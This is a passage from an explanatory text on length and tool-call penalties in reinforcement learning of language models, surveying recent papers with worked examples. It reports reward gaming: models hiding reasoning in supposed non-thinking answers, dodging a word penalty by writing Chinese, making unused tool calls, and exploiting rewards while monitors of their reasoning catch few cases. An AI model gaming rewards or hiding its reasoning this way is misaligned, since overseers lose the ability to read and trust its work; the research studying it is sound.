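Several of the flawed simulator rewards failed to penalize the use of some resource, or penalized it too little. A language model's resource use is easy to measure by counting the tokens it writes. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can write a great many. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 1,683 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 12,158 on AIME25, the 2025 round of a hard American school competition.

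Some of that length is waste, and training can add to it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with no penalty for length. Its replies to the MATH500 problems grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. They also trained a chat model on a learned reward, a type that tends to favour long answers, and its replies doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

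Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. The usual training algorithm turns rewards into comparisons between answers, which changes the penalty's effect.

### How group-relative training scores an answer

PPO, the standard algorithm in the earlier experiments, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network:

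1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely, and those in answers with negative advantages less likely.

If 2 of 8 answers are right and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

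A common way to add a length charge is

R = 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

where γ is now the price per token, not the discount factor. Wrong answers carry no charge, so the model can't gain by giving up quickly.

### How wrong answers distort the charge

Peng and colleagues worked out what this reward does in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. Before the division by the standard deviation, a correct answer of length L has an advantage of

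(1 − n/G) − γ × (L − (n/G) × L̄)

where n is the number of correct answers and L̄ is their average length. The first part is the credit for being right. The second should compare the answer with other correct answers, but it first multiplies their average length by the share of answers that are correct. Wrong answers earn zero however long they are, so they enter the average as if they had no length.

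Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct, with lengths of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. The correct answers average 2,000 tokens, but the comparison length is only a quarter of that, or 500. A fair comparison would add 0.10 to the 1,000-token answer's credit of 0.75 because it is shorter than the average correct answer, but the formula subtracts 0.05. The longer answer loses 0.25 instead of the 0.10 that a fair comparison would subtract. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

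The dilution has a limited effect here. Both correct answers still have positive advantages, 0.70 for the shorter and 0.50 for the longer, so training makes both more likely, and the gap between them is the same as under a fair comparison. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.35, which gives 2.0 and 1.43. The shorter answer ends up with a larger advantage than the 1.73 both would have had without a length charge, so dilution should matter more in variants of the algorithm that skip the division.

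Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a problem when every answer is right. Suppose four correct answers have 1,000 tokens and four have 1,010. Their rewards are 0.900 and 0.899, and their advantages are +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages when half the group is wrong and there is no length charge, so a ten-token difference now counts as much as correctness. Lowering γ, the charge per token, doesn't help, because γ cancels in the division. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own length term. When nearly all answers are right, the longer ones get negative advantages however small the charge is, so they drop any group in which every answer earns full marks.

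A fixed penalty per token also reduces the reward most on hard problems, which take more tokens to solve. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 1,700 tokens receives a reward of 0.83, and one of 8,300 tokens receives 0.17. At 10,000 tokens, a correct answer receives zero, the same as a wrong one.

### What the plain charge did, and a repair

Peng and colleagues tested the plain charge on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained it only on problems from past AIME and AMC competitions. The table shows results on an easy and a hard test set.

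| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME25 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| No length charge | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| Plain charge | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| Peng and colleagues' repair | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

The plain per-token charge shortened GSM8K replies by 87% and lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The training included no GSM8K problems, so the model must have learned brevity on competition problems and applied it to easier ones. On AIME25, where replies were originally longest, they shrank by only 22%.

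The repair, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), scores correctness and length separately. It compares each answer's correctness, 1 or 0, with the average for the other answers. For length, it compares only correct answers with each other. It converts each length to a number between 0 and 1, based on how many standard deviations the length is from the average, and takes the difference from the other correct answers. It then multiplies that difference by the share of answers that are correct, so the length penalty is close to zero on problems the model rarely solves.

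In the example with two correct answers, both start with an advantage of 0.86 for being right. Peng and colleagues tried several values for the overall strength of the length term, including 0.2. At that value, the shorter answer gains 0.02 and the longer one loses 0.02. The same difference in length would change the advantages more if the model solved the problem more often.

With DDCA, the model used 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy. It lost 1.3 points on AIME25, only about 6 fewer correct answers in 480 attempts. On the DeepSeek model, DDCA raised AIME25 accuracy from 21.9% to 26.5%, while training without a length penalty raised it to 25.0%.

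Peng and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek model with each half of the repair removed, and the results support the adjustment for difficulty more strongly than the separate comparison among correct answers. Without the adjustment, AIME25 accuracy fell back to 21.9%. Without the separate comparison, it fell only to 25.4%, and replies became longer. If dilution mainly made the penalty too harsh, you would expect shorter replies. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to dilution weakening the signal for efficiency, but this is hard to reconcile with their argument that dilution penalizes correct answers too much.

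Li and colleagues raise a concern about an earlier method that also measures length in standard deviations. On easy questions, a model's answers are all about the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and even a few extra tokens look extreme. In their test, one version of that method cut MATH500 replies to 1,265 tokens and accuracy to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained this way wrote one garbled line and answered −2i. DDCA uses the same kind of scaling, so it may fail the same way, although its GSM8K results show no sign of this.

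Their own method multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

With α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long receives 0.60. When rewards are 1 or 0, the length penalty affects only correct answers. The method makes more difference with graded rewards, as in chat, where a bad answer could otherwise compensate for its low quality by being short. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on AIME24 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The chat model's replies stayed at about their original length and scored slightly higher than the long ones. However, Li and colleagues had to set α separately for each kind of task, using 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat.

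### Did the model stop exploring?

A length penalty could make a model settle on one quick method and stop trying others. Peng and colleagues tested for this with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. If a model is right on 4 of 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is 73%. A model that always made the same attempt would gain nothing from a larger K.

DDCA's pass@K was higher than the baseline's at every K up to 16 on both AMC23 and AIME25, and on AIME25 it kept rising steeply as K increased. Peng and colleagues conclude that the token penalty didn't narrow the model's exploration.

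I think that claim is too strong. The baseline had no length penalty, and in the paper's neighbouring tests it was the model before any of this training. DDCA's lead could therefore come from the extra training, even if the length penalty reduced diversity somewhat. A comparison with a model given the same training without the penalty would be more informative. Pass@K also measures only whether answers are correct, so, as with the diversity bonuses, a model could reach more correct answers while using fewer methods. The test does rule out a severe collapse, in which repeated attempts would stop helping.

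### Reasoning moved into the answer

Some developers penalize thinking as a whole instead of penalizing each token. They train hybrid models, which choose for each question whether to write a thinking section before answering, and give a higher reward for a correct answer without one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu et al., 2026) describes how models gamed this reward.

In the basic reward of one such method, AutoThink, a reply with a thinking section earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while a reply without one earns 2 if right and −1 if wrong. A reply counts as having no thinking section if it opens with the marker that ends that section. A model can therefore write the marker first, do all its thinking in the answer, and still be scored as if it had not thought.

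Suppose a quick answer is right 40% of the time and a reasoned one 80%. Answering quickly earns 0.2 on average and thinking openly earns 0.8, so the reward function encourages the model to think, as intended. But thinking inside the answer, which hides the reasoning, earns 1.4, and it beats open thinking whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

After AutoThink's first training stage, "non-thinking" replies on AIME24 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for thinking replies. In one example, the model wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" in its supposed answer and later produced the end-of-thinking marker a second time.

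AdaptThink, another method, applies the same length cap to non-thinking replies on every question. Gan and colleagues point out that a full chain of reasoning on an easy question can be shorter than a bare solution to a hard one. A cap low enough to catch hidden reasoning on easy questions therefore also rejects bare solutions to hard ones.

Instead, they cap the length of non-thinking replies separately for each question. When the model thinks, it writes its reasoning first and then a solution. The cap is twice the average length of those solutions for the same question, or 1,000 tokens if none of the sampled replies used thinking. A non-thinking reply over the cap earns −2, even if it is right. In one of their examples, an untrained model wrote 1,342 tokens of thinking and a 479-token solution. Solutions of that length would give a cap of 958, which is too low for a non-thinking reply to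 hide that much reasoning but high enough for the 579-token direct answer their trained model gave.

The table compares the methods on AIME24. All start from the same DeepSeek model.

| Training | Tokens, non-thinking replies | Share of replies | Tokens, thinking replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 16,865 | 28.6% |
| AutoThink, first stage | 10,845 | 22.8% | 11,976 | 27.1% |
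| AutoThink, final stage | 4,537 | 13.3% | 10,655 | 34.1% |
| AdaptThink, default setting | 4,076 | 44.2% | 11,137 | 29.5% |
| Per-question cap | 995 | 1.7% | 8,633 | 37.7% |

The 995 figure comes from very few replies, because the model almost always used thinking on these problems. AMC23 is a better test because 29.4% of replies were non-thinking. Those replies averaged 859 tokens, compared with 1,499 for AdaptThink. Most of the saving on AIME24 came from shorter thinking replies, even though this reward doesn't penalize tokens in them. The 16,000-token limit on replies during training may partly explain why they were shorter.

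To check that the cap was responsible, Gan and colleagues trained a version without it and measured the share of non-thinking replies containing words such as "Wait". The share rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the cap, it was 5.1% at step 500. Counting these words is a fair detection method here because neither reward function rewards the model for avoiding them.

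The cap depends on text the model writes, so the model could raise the cap by padding the solutions in its thinking replies. The short non-thinking replies suggest this didn't happen.

Thinkless, a third method, avoids most hidden reasoning by first training the model on examples of both thinking and non-thinking replies. Its non-thinking replies averaged only 402 tokens on the three test sets where it gave any. But it needs about 2 million examples, 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning uses, and a far larger model has to write them.

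Models can also game the unit used to measure reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment with a penalty per word, which models evaded by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word.

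### Models that can't use a bigger budget

A developer who wants short answers from a model now may later want longer ones, when a problem justifies the extra tokens. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model, describes how models trained under rigid token budgets often can't make use of more tokens later. They still cut their reasoning short when given a larger allowance on a hard problem, which Kimi Team calls length overfitting.

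Li and colleagues' results seem to include a case of this. They trained a model with answers cut off at about 4,000 tokens, then tested it with a limit of about 32,000. On AIME24 it used 3,419 tokens and scored 32.5%, while a model trained without the cut-off used 12,885 and scored 41.0%. But the effect doesn't always appear. Gan and colleagues tested a public model that other researchers had trained with ThinkPrune, a method with a similar 4,000-token cut-off. It used 8,154 tokens on AIME24 and did about as well as before training.

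Kimi Team's remedy, Toggle, alternates between two reward functions every m training steps:

- **Budgeted phase:** reward = r if the model's average accuracy on the problem is below λ, or if the answer's length is within the problem's budget. Otherwise the reward is 0.
- **Free phase:** reward = r, up to the maximum length.

Here r is the ordinary reward for the answer and λ is a threshold that the developers choose. As a single formula, for training step t,

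reward = r × I(average accuracy < λ or length ≤ budget) when ⌊t/m⌋ is even, and r when it is odd

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, and ⌊t/m⌋ is t divided by m, rounded down. With m = 10, steps 0 to 9 are budgeted, steps 10 to 19 are free, and so on.

Each problem has its own budget. At the start of training, Kimi Team samples several answers to the problem and sets the budget to a chosen percentile of the correct answers' lengths. The budget stays fixed for the whole run.

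Suppose λ is 0.5, a problem's budget is 4,000 tokens, and the model writes a correct answer of 6,000 tokens. If the model solves the problem in 6 of 8 attempts, this answer receives a reward of 0 in a budgeted phase and 1 in a free phase. If the model solves it in only 2 of 8, the answer receives 1 in both phases. As in DDCA, the pressure to be brief applies mainly to problems the model can already solve, but here it starts at a threshold instead of growing gradually.

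Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. The model's output became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with a negligible effect on performance. The model did much less repeated checking and mechanical calculation. Its output was also shorter on science and general-knowledge questions when the training covered only mathematics and programming.

That saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether Toggle cures length overfitting. Testing that would require giving the trained model a larger token budget and checking whether its accuracy rises as much as that of a model trained without a budget. Toggle also follows a fixed schedule, whereas a Lagrangian budget, as used in video compression, adjusts its penalty according to how much of the resource the agent uses.

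### Does shorter reasoning tell people less?

Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning, or have a second model read it, to find out why the first model gave an answer and whether it is cheating. A penalty on each token of reasoning could teach the model to leave out the sentences they need.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with three kinds of length pressure on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. ThinkPrune cuts answers off at a fixed length. L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts reward when the answer is longer or shorter than the target. The third method gives correct answers extra reward for being shorter than others in their group. Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried the third method, but it worked for Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

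They measured faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how much a model's reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is 30%, because the reasoning adds 9 of the 30 missing percentage points. Monitorability is whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that something improper swayed the answer, such as the user's political views or a note saying that most colleagues favour option A. Its score is roughly the share of swayed answers that the reader catches, multiplied by the share of unswayed answers that the reader correctly doesn't flag.

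Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. On one model, L1 cut the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the faithfulness score from 38.4% to 21%. On another, the group-based reward cut the reasoning by 65%, but the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The main cause was that the trained models had become less consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make its answers predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Before L1 training, one model decided whether patients had diabetes almost entirely by their glucose level, and it gave glucose as the reason. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes for a quarter of patients with normal levels. Its faithfulness score on that task dropped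 from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Monitorability held up better. When the user's views had swayed the answer, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. It takes only one sentence to state that a user's politics affected the answer. The influence of misleading notes in medical questions was harder to detect under the tightest budget of 512 tokens, and the score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. For one model, the reader judged that the reasoning had ignored the note in 40% of the replies that followed the note's suggestion, up from 6% before training. Another model's reasoning still mentioned the note, but increasingly as confirmation of its own clinical argument.

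The loss was predicted by how much training had compressed the reasoning relative to the original model, rather than by the reasoning's final length. A developer therefore can't pick one safe length for every model. The tests left out agents that take long series of actions, where a hidden motive could do more damage.

Earlier results are mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, one study found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, while another confirmed in toy tasks that length penalties reduce it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, studied related qualities and found that compressing reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to inventing facts or less reliable across languages. They also built a variant that shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses in these qualities.

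Some evidence suggests that limits on length can help. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models and found that allowing longer replies in training may hold back gains in monitorability, even when it improves accuracy. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty kept its thinking section at about the same length while its answers grew rapidly. With the penalty, both sections grew together and the answers stayed shorter, though the longer reasoning was not necessarily more honest.

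Reasoning can also become useless even when models aren't charged for it. Researchers at Meta trained models to decide whether online posts broke the company's rules, rewarding them for correct verdicts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were practically empty. Measured factual errors also fell, but largely because the shorter explanations made fewer claims to check.

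*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that long reasoning can mislead too. Models were told to keep a reply within a word limit but rewarded only for exceeding it. They learned to write up to three times the limit, while still reasoning mostly about how to stay within it. Across this and two other tasks, a monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the replies that exploited the reward. So a model that games a length charge won't necessarily mention doing so in its reasoning.

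In their remedy, a language model reads a sample of replies from training, along with the reward each received, and describes what the reward seems to favour. This description is then added to the training prompts, so nobody has to know the flaw in advance. Monitorability scores rose by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the measure, and the models began to state what they were being rewarded for. In the coding task, where the reward favoured programs that failed some of the tests, one model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The method makes such behaviour easier to spot, but someone still has to correct the reward.

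## Charging agents for tool calls and helper agents

Besides using tokens, a language model working as an agent may query a search engine, run code or start helper agents, all of which take time and often money. A tool call can bring in information the model didn't have, so penalizing calls also penalizes exploration within the task.

### When extra calls are free

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools that look up compounds and calculate their properties. Each question comes with a reference list of the tool calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average. In one version, the reward was recall, the share of the listed calls that the model made with the right arguments, so extra calls had no effect on the reward.

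After training, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. It made 98% of the listed calls, but in 97% of episodes it used up its call allowance without giving an answer. It had no reason to stop, because answering earned no reward and ended the episode, while another call might still match one on the list.

Dariani and colleagues then replaced recall with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. Suppose a question needs three calls. An agent scores 1 if it makes exactly those three. The score falls to 0.86 if it adds one unnecessary call, 0.80 if it leaves out a needed one, and 0.29 if it makes 18 calls that include the right three. With three rewards that used F1, the agent averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and never ran out of calls before answering.

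F1 penalizes extra calls without anyone having to set the size of the penalty, but the designer needs a list of the right calls for every training question. A reward based only on the calls also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Dariani and colleagues used such a reward to train a Llama model that had already learned from worked examples. Its F1 score for choosing tools rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, but its share of right answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. With the same training, the Qwen model's share of right answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5%.

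### When every extra call has a price

Most tasks have no such list, so a designer may instead reduce the reward with each tool call. OTC, a 2025 method, rewards correct answers and penalizes heavy tool use. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

The argument is plausible, and it resembles the mountain car that learns to stand still. But Chen and colleagues didn't test OTC, and by their own summary, OTC reduced tool use while keeping performance competitive. The chemistry agent is also evidence against the worry, since F1 penalized extra calls from the first training step and the agent still made about three calls per question. However, its reward function also directly rewarded each needed call, which a reward for right answers doesn't do.

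Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Synthesize and Reward*. They trained models on simulated services such as banking, email and travel booking, where the number of calls in a reference solution is known. Their penalty grows with the number of calls over a budget. A strict budget equals the number of calls in the reference solution. Their preferred budget is 1.5 times that number, rounded up, so a four-call task has a budget of six. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests of tool use.

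| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty above the strict budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Penalty above the looser budget | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The strict budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that some extra calls are legitimate, because an agent on a complex task may need to gather information that the reference solution assumes.

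The penalty is surprisingly small for an effect of this size. Under the strict budget, making six calls on a four-call task lowers the reward by less than 0.04, out of a maximum of 1.3. Group-relative training can magnify a difference this small when the attempts otherwise score alike, but chance may also have contributed. When Abdelaziz and colleagues had a different language model write the training conversations, the same 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as it fell with the strict budget. I'd treat this as modest evidence for leaving some slack in the budget, and weaker evidence that a uniform charge stops agents from learning to use tools.

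### A smaller penalty on harder questions

Chen and colleagues' own method, EAPO, tries to penalize only the calls that a model could have done without. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them with tools switched off.
2. The fewest calls in any correct attempt becomes the baseline. Calls above the baseline count as extra.
3. The share of wrong attempts becomes the question's difficulty, d.
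4. An attempt with k extra calls has its reward multiplied by d + (1 − d)e^(−βk), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The attempts without tools are included because a model trained with tools may use them every time. In that case, the baseline would never fall to zero without these attempts, even for a question such as 1 + 1.

Suppose a correct answer took three extra calls and β is 0.2. The exponential term is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0.1, the answer keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 59% of its reward. On a hard question with a difficulty of 0.9, it keeps about 95%. Chen and colleagues used a much harsher β of 1 in their main experiments, which leaves 14% on the easy question and 90% on the hard one.

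The formula also delays the penalty without a schedule. Early in training the model gets most questions wrong, so nearly every question counts as hard. Different values of β gave similar performance over roughly the first 25 training steps, but very large values later reduced accuracy.

The table compares EAPO with ordinary GRPO, which did not charge for calls. The mathematics scores are percentages of problems solved, and the knowledge scores are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the accepted one.

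| Model and questions | GRPO score | Calls | EAPO score | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

Across these two models and a Llama model, EAPO's average scores were 7% to 10% higher than GRPO's in relative terms, with 18% to 25% fewer calls. The penalty seems to have reduced the calls. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. But the penalty doesn't account for all of the gain in accuracy, because the score fell almost as far, to 51.4, when Chen and colleagues instead removed a separate component that gives some tokens more weight in training.

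The mathematics results don't show that the model learned when not to use tools. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K without tools. After EAPO, it solved 92.0% and made 1.01 tool calls per problem, about as many as on the much harder AIME problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests consist mostly of hard problems and that measuring tool overuse would require a set of problems ranging from easy to hard.

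A lucky guess can also make the formula penalise searches the model needs. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly with two searches, and gets it right half the time from memory. If either of the two attempts without tools succeeds, the baseline drops to zero and both searches count as extra. With β at 1 and 14 attempts that use tools, a searched answer then earns 0.38 on average, less than the 0.50 for a guess. With β at 0.2, the searched answer earns 0.76. EAPO's scores show no sign that this happened on a large scale, but a designer who uses yes-or-no questions should probably choose a low β or more attempts without tools.

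### Charging only for correct answers

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, apply their charge only after an agent has answered correctly. They train agents that research questions on the web, sometimes with dozens of calls for a single question. The reward is a product of three numbers:

reward = correctness × tool efficiency × token efficiency

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, even if it used few calls. The tool-efficiency factor compares the attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls. It is 1 for the same number of calls, 0.76 for 1.5 times as many, 0.54 for twice as many and 0.24 for three times as many. One extra call therefore lowers the factor much more on a question that can be answered in two calls than on one that takes twenty. The token factor works the same way.

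With this reward and some preliminary training on short, successful examples, an existing research agent cut its calls per question from 20.56 to 10.61 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. Instructing the original agent to limit its calls reduced them only to 18.70, and accuracy fell to 66.3%.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the reward while training a second model. The table gives accuracy and calls per question on GAIA and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

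| Reward | BrowseComp accuracy | Calls | GAIA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.9% | 65.5 | 66.5% | 24.5 |
| Correctness only | 33.9% | 74.1 | 64.1% | 25.4 |
| Efficiency only | 0.7% | 0.2 | 13.6% | 0.07 |
| All three factors | 32.8% | 47.2 | 69.9% | 20.1 |

An agent rewarded only for efficiency stops searching almost entirely and answers at once. Nothing in that reward favours a right answer, so this extreme case gives little information about a moderate charge subtracted from a reward for correctness. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more useful. On BrowseComp, the efficiency factors cut calls by 36% and lowered accuracy by about one point. On GAIA, they cut calls by 21% and accuracy was almost six points higher.

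The published formula divides the number of extra calls by the sum of the fewest calls in any correct attempt and a tiny constant. If one attempt succeeds with no calls, this ratio becomes enormous for every attempt that made any, and a correct answer that took a single search earns practically zero, the same as a wrong one. EAPO would still give that answer part of the reward. Xie and colleagues trained mainly on complex research tasks, where a correct answer without any search should be rare.

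Xie and colleagues also count every tool call equally, although they acknowledge that tools differ in delay and price. An agent could reduce its count by replacing several cheap searches with one expensive call.

### Calls whose results go unused

Counting an agent's tool calls doesn't show whether it used the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which research agents earn reward for correctly formatted calls and correct answers even though their reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

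Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a wider choice of tools. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages a search finds. This shows a rigid habit, but the agent might still have been using the search results. However, when they replaced the text of a tool's reply with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. They print one example and report that the pattern was consistent.

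The reward in this training included no charge for calls, so useless calls did not reduce it. A charge would probably discourage them, but the agent might then answer from memory, which is no better grounded in evidence.

Ma and colleagues' repair, Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to judge after each call whether the reply was helpful, and to cite the passages it relies on. The agent earns reward for valid citations and for answers that the cited passages support. To check that its judgements depend on the evidence, the training software sometimes replaces a cited passage with unrelated text. The agent earns more if it then becomes less likely to judge the reply helpful. If it had judged the reply unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the agent earns more if it becomes more likely to judge the reply helpful.

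On seven sets of questions, a language-model judge accepted 4 to 11 percentage points more of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers than of the retrained DeepResearcher's. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score less. On a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The test with altered passages still measures only the agent's verdict on the evidence, so an agent could learn to give accurate verdicts and then answer from memory. The reward for supported answers makes this harder. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, so training on this test may teach the agent to accept anything that looks relevant.

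### Paying an orchestrator to use helpers

An agent can also hand work to other agents. In Kimi Team's K2.5 model, a main agent called the orchestrator can split a task into parts and start helper agents that work on them at the same time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls the Kimi system the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained for this role.

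Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the helpers fixed. A group of agents can reach the right answer despite a bad helper, or fail despite a good one, so the final result doesn't reliably show which helpers to reward. With fixed helpers, the orchestrator can treat their reports like the output of any other tool.

The orchestrator tended to settle into doing all the work itself, which Kimi Team calls serial collapse. This may happen for the same reason as with Norman and Clune's slot-machine agents. An orchestrator that can't yet divide a task well gains little from helpers, so it doesn't get the practice at dividing tasks that would make them useful.

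Kimi Team therefore added a bonus for starting helpers, but this invited a different failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many helpers without dividing the task in any meaningful way. A second bonus rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the helpers finish. The full reward is

reward = λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks + task result

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the two bonuses.

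The second bonus reduces the incentive to start helpers that achieve nothing, but it can also be gamed, because helpers finish trivial subtasks most reliably. An orchestrator could earn both bonuses by asking twenty helpers for facts it doesn't need. Kimi Team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, as designers sometimes do with exploration bonuses, so by the end only the task result counted.

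Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. That fits Kimi Team's account, but the main report gives no results for training without either bonus, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed. The choice of training tasks may also have mattered, because many were too long for one agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Such tasks favour dividing the work even without a bonus.

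### Counting only the longest branch

Kimi Team also had to decide how to measure the resources that a team uses. Counting every step by every agent would give the orchestrator no credit for saving time. Instead, they limit critical steps, which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper in each group that runs in parallel:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

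Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three helpers, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, and then takes one more step itself. The team has taken 22 steps in total, but only 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask between two helpers that take 5 steps each, the total is still 22, but the critical steps fall to 1 + 6 + 1 = 8.

Critical steps measure waiting time, which may not be what matters most to whoever pays for the computation. If the orchestrator in the example also starts five useless helpers that take 3 steps each, the total number of steps rises from 22 to 37, while the critical steps stay at 8. The limit therefore neither rewards nor discourages useless helpers, as long as they finish before the slowest useful one.

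On WideSearch, a test of gathering many pieces of information, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a fixed reference time, while the team's time stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that reference.

Accuracy also improved:

| Test | Single agent | With helpers |
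|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Kimi Team's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The BrowseComp comparison overstates the value of helpers. A long search fills a model's context window, and helpers ease this problem because each has its own window and sends back only its results. A single agent can also ease it by discarding its history. The single agent scored 74.9% with that method, which leaves a gap of 3.5 points instead of 17.8. Kimi Team's own test consists of very large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents, which suit parallel work especially well.

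### Measuring cost but rewarding only the outcome

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure critical steps in much the same way in *From Delegation to Coordination*, but their method, LEAD-RL, leaves them out of the reward. It rewards the team of agents only for a correct final answer, with no bonus for starting helpers and no penalty for tokens or steps.

They also measure speedup, the total number of steps divided by the critical steps, but don't rely on it alone because useless helpers can inflate it. In the invented example, the team with the divided subtask has a speedup of 22/8 = 2.75. Adding the five useless helpers raises it to 37/8 ≈ 4.6, although the team is no faster. An orchestrator rewarded for speedup would have an incentive to start them.

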